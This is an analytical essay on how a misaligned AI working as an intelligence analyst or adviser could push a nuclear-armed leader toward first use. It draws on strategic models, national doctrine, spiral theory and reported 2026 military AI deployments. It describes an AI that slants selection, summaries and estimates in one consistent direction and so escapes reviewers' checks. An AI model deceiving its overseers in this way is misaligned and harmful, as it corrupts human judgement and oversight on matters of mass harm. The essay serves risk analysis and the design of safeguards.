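# Manipulated threat perception as a route from misaligned AI to nuclear use

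## Who decides on nuclear use, who advises, and where AI now takes part

Threat perception is a leader's belief about what an adversary intends and is able to do. Leaders rely on others to form that belief. Agencies collect information, analysts interpret it, and aides condense it, so anyone involved in enough of those steps can change what the leader believes. In the nuclear case, the worst outcome is first use (using a nuclear weapon, on any scale, before the enemy has) by a leader who wrongly thinks an attack is coming. People have always been able to mislead leaders in this way. The newer worry is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might work as an analyst or adviser to a nuclear-armed government and increase a leader's fear of attack until the leader strikes.

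Governments have at least a partial safeguard against a machine launching weapons by itself, and against a faulty sensor reporting missiles where none are flying. The United States has declared that a human will stay in the loop for launch decisions. Its attack-warning system also draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings, advice and orders. Data from radar and infrared satellites have to agree, for example. Neither safeguard does much about a leader's false belief. A president who orders an attack after a month of slanted briefings is still a human in the loop, and if nobody has reported a missile, there is no report for the sensors to confirm.

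### Who can give the order

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, the president doesn't need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. The service attributes this power to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* puts more weight on policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948.

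In the United States, advisers can counsel the president on nuclear use but cannot veto the decision. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The United States has never adopted a no-first-use policy, and the laws of armed conflict are the only legal barrier to first use.

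Russia's published nuclear doctrine also reserves the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have communications briefcases like his, but it is not publicly clear whether an order needs either of them. China puts its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. It is also not publicly clear whether he could order nuclear use without the other members. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that China officially has a no-first-use policy. So in all three countries, anyone trying to bring about nuclear use by persuasion would have to convince one person or a handful.

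### Minutes or weeks

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to shore might take half that. Warning centres have to detect the launch, check it and report it. The president then joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other commanders, who describe the attack and the options. The president picks a prepared plan (or asks for another if there is time), proves his identity with a code and gives the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to think. But Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, stresses that current policy lets a president "ride out" an attack rather than decide during it, because enough US forces would survive to retaliate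 afterwards.

A president has more time to decide in a growing crisis than after a warning of missiles in flight. If a conventional war is going badly, or an adversary has started moving its forces in ways nobody can quite explain, the president may have days or weeks to question the analysts, bring in outsiders, consult allies or call the other leader. Many more reports also accumulate in that time. A missile warning consists of a few facts from a few sensors, whereas a picture of enemy intentions is built from hundreds of assessments, each of which somebody selected, shortened and worded. A biased adviser therefore has many chances to slant that picture, though its critics also have many chances to notice.

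An AI with no connection to the warning system could still affect a president's ten-minute decision on whether to launch, through the advice it gave beforehand. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch options argue that, in today's security environment, a president and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous warning data as an all-out attack. That is probably right, but how a president reads the data depends on what he already believes. After three weeks of reports that the enemy is preparing to strike, the same data would look more like an attack.

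### From collection to the leader's desk

Information on an adversary starts with collection: satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources, and openly published material. Specialists translate and sort it. Analysts write assessments, other analysts and their managers edit and combine them, and staff decide what goes into the briefings that the leader and the closest advisers see. At each hand-off most of the material drops out. An AI could enter at any of these points, and it could do four rather different jobs there:

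- **Selecting** which images or intercepts an analyst sees at all. Mistakes here are the hardest to notice, because the reader has no way of missing a document that never arrived.
- **Summarising.** A Pentagon team built an agent that drafts spot reports for the White House's World Cup task force, and MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives the saving as 20 minutes cut to 90 seconds. Football security is a long way from nuclear policy, but the job of turning raw events into short text for officials is the same.
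- **Estimating** how likely something is. Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for a US government client, four months ahead and with 80% certainty. The company also claims to alert government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. One correct forecast shows little without a count of the wrong ones. Still, the product is the very number at issue here, the probability that a state is about to attack.
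- **Recommending** what to do. Maven, a Pentagon targeting and intelligence platform, already proposes weapons and assembles strike packages, according to Air Force Times.

### The claim as a chain

An AI somewhere in the building is not enough for the danger in question. The condition to worry about is advisory capture, in which an AI whose aims differ from the leader's shapes much of the analysis that reaches the leader. For advisory capture to end in nuclear use, all of the following have to hold:

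1. **Access.** The AI's output gets into what the leader or the closest advisers read.
2. **Trust.** They give it weight, directly or because they take it for ordinary staff work.
3. **Shift.** It raises the leader's estimate that the enemy will attack.
4. **No correction.** Other analysts, advisers, allies or the adversary itself fail to bring the estimate back down in time.
5. **Order.** The leader, now afraid, chooses first use over waiting, mobilising or talking.

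Each step presupposes the ones above it, so the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities (the bar reads "given"):

P(first use by this route) = P(access) × P(trust | access) × P(shift | access, trust) × P(no correction | access, trust, shift) × P(order | all four)

As an illustration, if each of the five factors were one half, the product would be 1/32, or about 3%. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so a government that made uncorrected error very rare would keep the overall probability very low, whatever the other four factors were. Using values from quiet times would be a mistake, because a severe crisis probably raises several factors at once, as officials rely more on a fast tool and have fewer hours to check it.

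The product also has to include the probability that the AI is misaligned in a way that gives it some reason to frighten its users. The five steps can happen without this misalignment, and CNN reported that in the spring of 2026 an honest mistake followed the same route.

CNN reported on 18 September that, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with open sources and identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Commanders took it for an ordinary report. Aircraft were in the air and an armed boarding party was getting ready when officials looked at the report again, found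 that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", a quote that The Straits Times also carried in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

CNN's story rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. If the account is accurate, the conditions of access, trust and shift were all met, and correction worked, but late. The correction is only partly reassuring, because mistakes that nobody catches are not reported as mistakes. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before.

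This case still falls far short of the full chain from misaligned AI to nuclear use. It involved commanders and a boarding, not a president or a nuclear order, and nothing suggests that the chatbot had an aim. Checking a misaligned adviser would be a different problem. Ordinary errors vary in direction, so some cancel out over many reports, but a system with an aim would err repeatedly in the same direction. It might do so mostly on questions about an enemy's intentions, which people cannot settle by inspecting cargo.

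### AI in defence and intelligence work in late 2026

Most public information concerns the United States, where some names have changed. The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War, and an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The Pentagon's AI office has therefore become the Super Intelligence Office, without any change in the technology or the law (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

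General-purpose chatbots have spread quickly in the US Defense Department. GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025, gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026), published the same week, attributes its higher figure to another senior official. The two counts conflict, but both are more than half the workforce. Much of this use is office work on unclassified networks, so it is weak evidence about AI's role in nuclear advice.

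Classified work is more relevant here. Mazol said that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs, which restrict information even further. In May 2026 the War Department had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on classified networks. The terms allow "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026). It was not clear how the department would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

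Anthropic was not among the eight. It had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. According to the Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*, a federal judge ruled in August that the administration had illegally retaliated. By then, Anthropic's model Claude had done some of the most consequential military AI work on public record. According to Air Force Times, Palantir's Maven Smart System merges satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar and signals intelligence in one interface, where Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Military sources told the Washington Post that AI was turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations, a claim repeated in Computer Weekly's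 *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. It is not publicly clear whether Claude still runs inside Maven.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a smaller role for AI in the same campaign. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites went through an older process of deliberate selection. Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike that hit a school. So even in the war where the US military has used AI most visibly, AI was one contributor among several.

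There is less evidence about AI in NC3 itself, and experts differ. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who write on military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some work continued, such as on NC3 cybersecurity. Dumbacher describes the current modernisation as mostly a move from analog to digital equipment, with AI likely to be used in nuclear planning, integrating intelligence data, and early warning. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, argued on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be used throughout NC3 and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

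Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he worried more about adjacent systems, where he thought AI was almost certain to spread. A chatbot that helps with an ordinary assessment can influence a later nuclear one without the decision-makers knowing it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described AI as already beginning to influence how leaders read warnings and judge an adversary's intentions.

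How much AI-written analysis reaches a president, and whether it is labeled as such, is not public. Officials told CNN that the US government has no single standard for checking what AI produces. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who runs the Maven program, and the Super Intelligence Office's website had been reduced to two names. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, said on ChinaTalk that how the American and Chinese militaries are integrating AI is "obviously a well-kept secret". Estimates of the access link therefore have to start from the American evidence, and for Russia and China they are closer to guesses.

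## What a leader would have to believe to use nuclear weapons first

If a leader trusts an AI's analysis, whether nuclear use could follow depends on what the leader would have to believe, and how confidently, for using nuclear weapons first to look better than the alternatives. Since the 1950s, strategists have studied how confident the leader would have to be, mostly with a model that takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

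### Four beliefs

Any of these four beliefs could help to make first use look rational:

- The enemy is about to attack with nuclear weapons.
- If we wait, we will lose the weapons or the leaders that our retaliation depends on.
- The balance of power is turning against us for good, so a war later would be worse than a war now.
- We are losing a conventional war, and a limited nuclear strike would prevent the defeat.

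The beliefs that an attack is imminent and that it would destroy forces or leaders both depend on fear of a first strike, a large nuclear attack meant to destroy much of the victim's ability to retaliate. A leader needs both beliefs to have a motive for preemptive attack, which means attacking because an enemy attack seems imminent. A leader who expects an attack but trusts the submarines to survive it can wait, and a leader with exposed missiles has no reason to hurry if no attack seems likely.

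Experts disagree about how well the United States could ride out a nuclear attack before retaliating. Dumbacher thinks a president can wait because enough forces would survive. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, was more worried about the people and communications links that control those forces. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) wrote that retaliation after an attack "leans precariously on a vulnerable command system", and he thought launching on warning infeasible and unsafe. Both views can be right, since a surviving submarine is of little use if nobody can send it an order. Hermann, writing about US–Soviet relations, reported general agreement among specialists that stability would improve if both governments trusted their command systems to ride out an attack. So a president might fear losing the command system even with many submarines at sea, and an adviser could play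 on that fear.

The belief that the military balance is worsening can lead to preventive attack, even without any sign that the enemy is preparing one. Political scientist Richard Betts describes the reasoning as a belief that war is inevitable and the enemy is growing stronger, so it is better to fight now. He objects that almost nobody can know that war is inevitable, while the costs of starting one are certain. In *Striking First*, Betts (2003) recounts that some Americans, including the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, argued for attacking the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. Others considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s. But Stalin died within a few years, and Nixon's diplomacy turned Mao into a tacit ally. Betts thinks that officials not far below the top took these proposals seriously. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a document in the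 US Defense Department's reading room, preventive war never got a serious hearing during the American nuclear monopoly, mainly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. On either account, the proposals didn't persuade a president.

A false forecast of long-term decline would be harder for critics to refute than a false report of an imminent attack, because events might not disprove it for a decade. But it would give a leader much less reason to act immediately.

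Limited use to avert a conventional defeat requires a quite different belief, that the enemy would back off after a small nuclear strike. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that no one knows whether a limited nuclear war can be kept from escalating. Suppose the leader rates defeat as 30 on a scale of harm, all-out nuclear war as 100, and a successful limited strike as 0. A limited strike then looks better than defeat only if the leader puts the chance of all-out war below 30%. To encourage this kind of first use, a misaligned adviser would have to portray the enemy as cautious, and weeks of reports that the enemy is eager to strike would undermine that portrayal.

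### The critical probability

The case where the leader fears an attack has a standard model. Let p be the leader's probability that the enemy will attack. Striking first costs L1 whatever the enemy planned, because the enemy's surviving weapons hit back. Being struck first costs L2. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. The leader then compares:

- cost of striking first = L1
- expected cost of waiting = p × L2 + (1 − p) × 0 = p × L2

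Striking first looks better when p × L2 is greater than L1, which is the same as

p > L1 / L2

The ratio L1/L2 is the critical probability of attack, above which striking first looks less bad than waiting. If the loss from striking first (L1) is 60 and the loss from being attacked first (L2) is 100, the ratio is 0.6. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 50% expects to lose 50 by waiting, which is less than 60, and so waits. At 70%, the expected loss from waiting is 70, and the leader strikes.

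Now suppose the enemy moves most of its missiles onto submarines, so that a first strike would destroy few of them. Retaliation would then do nearly as much damage as an enemy first strike, and L1 might rise to 95, which would raise the critical probability to 0.95. A leader who is 70% sure of an attack would wait, since an expected loss of 70 is better than a certain loss of 95. A deceiver who could have succeeded before by making the leader fairly worried would have to make the leader almost certain of an attack, which takes far stronger evidence.

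How easily a leader can be frightened into striking first depends on the enemy's forces. A Russian leader is harder to frighten when American submarines can survive a Russian attack, and an American president is harder to frighten when Russian missiles can survive an American one. A government that builds weapons able to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos makes its adversary's leader easier to deceive.

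Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist and later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, gave a version of this model in a talk in December 1960. He called the threshold the "critical risk". Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, measured outcomes by how much a government values them, writing v11 for no all-out war, v21 for striking first and v12 for being struck first. The critical risk is then

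(v11 − v21) / (v11 − v12)

which reduces to L1/L2 if peace is worth 0, striking first −L1 and being struck −L2. Ellsberg's worry was that very vulnerable American forces would give the Soviet Union a low critical risk. A Soviet attack could then be a rational response even to "highly ambiguous indications" of an American one, and he noted that any warning system produces such indications from time to time.

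Ellsberg used the example of putting intermediate-range missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. Soviet forces could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add only a little to American retaliation, though on the usual reasoning of the time that made them look useful. They would do a lot of damage if the United States fired first. They would therefore make waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union without making a Soviet first strike much less attractive, and the Soviet critical risk would fall. Ellsberg preferred missile submarines and mobile missiles, which could survive an attack without adding much to an American first strike. RAND analysts were still making the same basic comparison in the 1980s. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) judged American and Soviet forces by comparing how badly a side would fare if it struck first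 with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked attack.

Waiting is often costly even when no attack comes. Among the things that could make peace look worse to Soviet leaders, Ellsberg listed losses in a limited war, lost alliances and uprisings at home. Write W for the cost of waiting with no nuclear attack. The expected cost of waiting becomes (1 − p) × W + p × L2, and as long as W is below L1, the critical probability becomes

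(L1 − W) / (L2 − W)

With L2 still at 100, it takes these values:

| Cost of waiting if no attack comes (W) | Critical probability if L1 = 60 | Critical probability if L1 = 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern would be the same with others. A leader who is losing a conventional war, or who expects the balance to worsen, needs less fear of attack to strike first. A modest fear might be enough if the enemy's forces are vulnerable, but if they can survive a first strike, the leader needs to be nearly sure of an attack, even when peace looks bad.

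All of these losses are also estimates, and staff or an AI could get them wrong. An assessment that a first strike would destroy almost every enemy missile might cut the leader's L1 from 60 to 40, lowering the critical probability from 0.6 to 0.4, even if it didn't cover enemy intentions. Reviewers who check only the warnings of attack would miss this, so the estimates of what a first strike could achieve deserve at least as much scrutiny.

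### Schelling's reciprocal fear

The simple model treats the enemy's decision as fixed. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed what happens when each side knows that the other is afraid, in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other will, or because he fears the other expects him to shoot.

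Schelling found that these fears do not multiply into an attack between two calculating players. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and simultaneous attack 0. He also gave each side some probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake, and assumed both sides knew these probabilities. When the probability is 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 0.8 on each side, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these payoffs, the switch comes at a probability of 0.5. Below that, fear of the other side's fear adds nothing to the danger, because each side can see that the basic risk gives neither a reason to attack.

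His general condition matches the critical probability. He compared the odds of attack with the cost of wrongly attacking divided by the cost of wrongly holding back. In the notation used above, a leader strikes when

p / (1 − p) > L1 / (L2 − L1)

For L1 = 60 that means odds of 1.5 to 1, and for L1 = 95 it means 19 to 1.

If leaders decided like this, a deceiver could raise a leader's fear of attack from 5% to 50% without changing the decision, as long as the threshold was 60%. But Schelling also described two ways in which fear can multiply. One is nervousness: a nervous person is more likely to shoot by accident, which makes the other person nervous too, and each makes the other worse. The other works through warning systems and doesn't require anyone to panic. Making a system quicker to recognise a real attack also makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. A government that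 thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real one. This makes it more dangerous to its adversary, which may adjust its own warning system in turn. Depending on the numbers, the process either settles down or keeps escalating.

I think the more realistic danger from an AI adviser that exaggerates threats is that its reports lead a government to put forces on higher alert or spend less time checking warnings. That would raise the chance of war even if the leader never came near the critical probability.

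In one of Schelling's examples, only one player is likely to attack irrationally. The other attacks first in self-defence, and the irrational player, knowing this, attacks too. So deceiving one government might be enough to make both attack, if the other notices the deceived government's fear and takes it seriously. Schelling also thought that a side can gain by visibly giving up its ability to launch a surprise attack, because the other side then has less to fear.

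### Why a frightened leader might still wait

The political scientist Robert Powell argued that strategists had concentrated too much on the advantage of striking first. He accepted that preemption can look like "the least of evils" when there is such an advantage and war seems likely enough. But *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) covers games in which striking first brings an advantage and nobody ever does it. Powell identified four general conditions that guarantee stability, and concluded that a first-strike advantage is only one of several interacting factors.

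A leader who can also concede the dispute may never strike first, however high p goes. Suppose conceding means a loss of 40 and reliably ends the danger, while striking first means a loss of 60. The leader then waits when p is below 40% and concedes when it is above 40%. To choose a first strike instead, the leader has to believe that concessions would not stop the attack. A deceiver would have to create that belief as well, and it is harder to sustain if the enemy keeps offering terms.

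Historically, leaders also seem reluctant to preempt. Betts cites a study by Dan Reiter that found only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and Israel's attack in 1967. Betts thinks only Israel's was clearly right. Governments can seldom tell whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or merely cautious, and striking is certain to do harm, while the enemy may never attack. This is decent evidence that the threshold is high in practice, but all three wars began with conventional weapons, and three cases are weak evidence of what a leader would do if they expected to lose the capital within the hour.

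Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, gives another reason such leaders may be rare. In his model, conventional war becomes much less likely if either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, presumably because both governments can see that the war might turn nuclear. That effect depends on each government having roughly accurate expectations about the other, and a deceiver would try to change those expectations.

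The model also reduces the decision to a single choice between striking and waiting, but a leader in a slow crisis can wait a day and learn more. This makes waiting worth more than the formula implies, unless the leader thinks a day's delay would be fatal. The model also treats L1 as independent of p, although the signs that make an attack look likely usually include submarines leaving port and mobile missiles dispersing, which make the enemy's forces harder to destroy. A leader who believes reports of those preparations should expect greater losses from striking first. To push a leader toward preemption, the reports would have to show an enemy that is about to attack and still easy to disarm.

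Other omissions make the danger look smaller than it is. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, pointed out that calculations of cost miss factors such as desperation, fatalism and fear. A fatalistic leader might strike when the calculation favors waiting. Schelling doubted that governments decide as single minds. In his account, a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and how forceful particular advisers are. An AI that can finish any study in minutes would affect which studies are ready in time.

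The model also leaves out the moral and political weight of using nuclear weapons. *Politically Unthinkable* argues that a plausible scenario has to explain how the decision came about and why the leader stopped seeing nuclear use as unattractive. The AI scenario should have to explain this too, and a high p alone doesn't do so. Ellsberg called his own framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions". Here it is most useful for showing which beliefs have to change, and roughly how far.

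### When governments say they would use nuclear weapons first

Published doctrine shows which of these beliefs a government has said would justify first use. It doesn't bind a leader in a crisis, but staff will have planned and trained around it.

Russia's president approved the current *Fundamentals of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* in November 2024. It permits nuclear use if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies, or that a mass of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones is crossing the Russian border. It also permits use in response to attacks on facilities that Russia's nuclear forces need in order to retaliate, and to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required conventional aggression to threaten the existence of the state. The current text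 doesn't list an attack that Russian leaders merely expect as grounds for nuclear use, although Soviet planners took preemption seriously.

The United States is vague about when it would use nuclear weapons first. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* reserves nuclear use for extreme circumstances, to defend the vital interests of the United States or its allies and partners. The Biden administration considered a no-first-use policy for the review and rejected it as too risky. The review neither names an imminent attack as a ground for first use nor rules it out, so the president would have to judge whether one justified it.

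China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and its 2019 defence white paper repeats that it will not do so at any time or under any circumstances. Outsiders can't verify what Chinese leaders would do under pressure. Still, a leader who wanted to strike preemptively would have to abandon that promise, and colleagues could cite it to argue against the strike.

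Pakistan has published no full doctrine, and its officials have refused to rule out first use. The most detailed account comes from Khalid Kidwai, the general who for years ran the organisation that manages the arsenal. He told Italian researchers in about 2002 that the country might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. These conditions mostly concern defeat in a conventional war, and an observer could check several of them, such as the loss of territory.

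North Korea's law of September 2022 comes closest to allowing nuclear use on the basis of fear alone. It permits nuclear use if the leadership judges that a nuclear attack is approaching, or that any attack, nuclear or not, is approaching against the leadership or the nuclear command. Another clause permits nuclear use to keep a war from widening or dragging on. The law also calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

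| State | Enemy nuclear attack expected | Attack on leadership or nuclear command | Defeat in a conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Only once data show a launch | Yes, if it would hinder retaliation | Yes, if sovereignty or territory is critically threatened |
| United States | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| China | No | No | No |
| Pakistan | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, on Kidwai's account |
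| North Korea | Yes | Yes, even if only expected | Yes, to limit or shorten the war |

None of the five declared policies lists a worsening balance of power as a reason for first use. On paper, then, a false belief that an attack is imminent would do the most to justify first use in North Korea and the least in China. But American retaliation after a North Korean first strike would probably end Kim Jong Un's rule, so his loss from striking first (L1) is close to his loss from being attacked first (L2). To strike first, he would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming, or already believe that he was finished.

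## How two states come to fear attack without anyone deceiving them

A leader can come to think an enemy attack is much more likely without being deceived. Two governments that both want peace can frighten each other by taking ordinary precautions, and honest analysts can then misread the other side's response. An AI that exaggerated threats would add to fears that already grow without deception, so its effect would depend on how those fears grow and what usually stops them.

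### The security dilemma and the spiral model

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this dilemma with life inside a country, where a householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a large fleet, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but thinks the British often overlooked how their own fleet looked from Germany.

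In his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described where this can lead. He called it the spiral model, in which each side's defensive measures look aggressive to the other and drive both toward conflict. It goes roughly like this:

1. State A feels unsafe, so it arms or issues threats, expecting state B to become more careful.
2. B had no plan to attack. It sees A preparing for war, and arms too.
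3. A knows that its own measures were defensive and assumes B knows this as well. It therefore takes B's response as a sign of hostility rather than fear.
4. A decides that its first measures were too mild and adds more, and B reasons the same way.

The mistake in step 3 makes a spiral worse, but a spiral can start without it. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes one type in which a state knows that its precautions threaten others but takes them anyway because it sees no safer way to protect itself.

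### The deterrence model and the problem of telling them apart

The deterrence model predicts that concessions, rather than threats, lead to war. A state gives way in the hope of better behaviour, but the other side concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first state stands firm, the other doesn't believe it and keeps pushing until war breaks out. Hitler's Germany in the 1930s is the usual example. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes on Jervis's book, concludes that conciliation is safer in a spiral and firmness is safer against an aggressor. A government that chooses the wrong policy makes war more likely.

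Either aggression or fear can often explain an adversary's conduct. A state that sends its missile submarines to sea may be preparing to strike, or it may fear losing them in port. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) gives the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. For at least ten years after Prussia defeated France in 1871, most European statesmen thought he had aggressive plans, when his main aim was to protect what Germany already had. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like those he had earlier used to set up a war.

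Jervis thought that the Cold War argument between spiral theorists and supporters of deterrence was essentially a disagreement about Soviet intentions. The two sides could agree on how states behave in general, and even on what the Soviet Union had done. An adviser whom a leader trusts to judge whether an adversary is greedy or frightened could therefore change the leader's policy without falsifying any reports.

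### How honest observers misread an adversary

Jervis's first hypothesis was that decision-makers fit new information into the beliefs they already hold, and more so when the information is ambiguous. In an experiment he cites, people took longer to recognise playing cards with the wrong colours than normal ones, and at first some saw the odd cards as normal. Jervis didn't think fitting information to beliefs was necessarily irrational, because every theory has some evidence against it, and a government that changed its view of an adversary with each new report would be ineffective. According to Jervis, even Churchill, who was right about Hitler, did not weigh each Nazi action open-mindedly against the appeasers' explanation. Still, Jervis suspected that decision-makers err more often by holding on to a view too long than by giving it up too easily.

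They also tend to see other states as more hostile than those states are, partly because some officials think it is their job to be suspicious and others feel that suspicion is safer. In another experiment, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis thought something similar had happened to the permanent officials of the British Foreign Office, who overestimated German aggressiveness before 1914.

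A third tendency is to see the adversary as more centralised and coordinated than it is. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved more provocatively than their governments wanted. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious. A similar mistake in a nuclear crisis could lead a government to interpret one commander's unauthorised move, or an exercise scheduled a year earlier, as part of a plan.

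The tendency that contributes most directly to a spiral is failing to notice how threatening one's own side looks. The MIT notes suggest that states think well of themselves, blame circumstances for their own aggressive acts, and assume that the other side understands this. Schoolbooks add to the problem by leaving out harm their country has done to others. A government that thinks it has given its adversary no cause for fear can explain the adversary's arming only as a sign that it means harm.

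### July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June 1914, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia with German backing. Russia mobilised in support of Serbia. Germany's war plan depended on beating France before the Russian army was ready, so German generals saw each day of Russian mobilisation as lost time. Within a week of the Austrian declaration, most of Europe's major powers were at war.

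In the spring of 1914 Britain agreed to naval talks with Russia, and German intelligence found out almost at once. Grey, the British foreign secretary, denied that any talks were under way, so Berlin had little reason to believe his later assurances. On 30 July the Kaiser wrote that Britain, France and Russia had agreed to use the Serbian conflict as a pretext for a war of annihilation against Germany. The British cabinet was in fact still divided over whether to fight.

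In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) used content analysis to study messages between top policymakers, sorting their statements into categories and counting them. He tested whether leaders under more stress would pay more attention to time and to the immediate future, and compared how they saw the options open to themselves, their allies and their enemies. The counts broadly supported his hypotheses. As the crisis deepened, leaders wrote more about time, and they mostly described their own side as having little choice and the enemy as still having several options.

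Leaders who think they can no longer concede may strike first when they would otherwise have backed down. Each leader may also wait for the other to use options that the other doesn't believe they have.

Jervis objected that counts like Holsti's, including those in related work by Holsti and two colleagues, did not accurately measure what leaders perceived or intended. A leader who writes that he has no choice may also be trying to win over an ally or shift the blame. July 1914 also isn't a pure case of a spiral. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted the war, and some German generals certainly preferred fighting Russia then to fighting it a few years later. July 1914 is therefore better evidence that fear and deadlines can take away leaders' ways out of a crisis than that a war can happen when nobody wants one.

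### When rational states spiral

States may come to fear each other without making cognitive errors. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), asks what would happen between states that made none. He defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state cooperates when its trust is above a threshold, which works much like the critical probability because it depends on what the state would lose by being exploited. Kydd found that two peaceful states could still spiral into hostility if each was unsure enough of the other. But he thought that in most spirals at least one of the states really is a danger.

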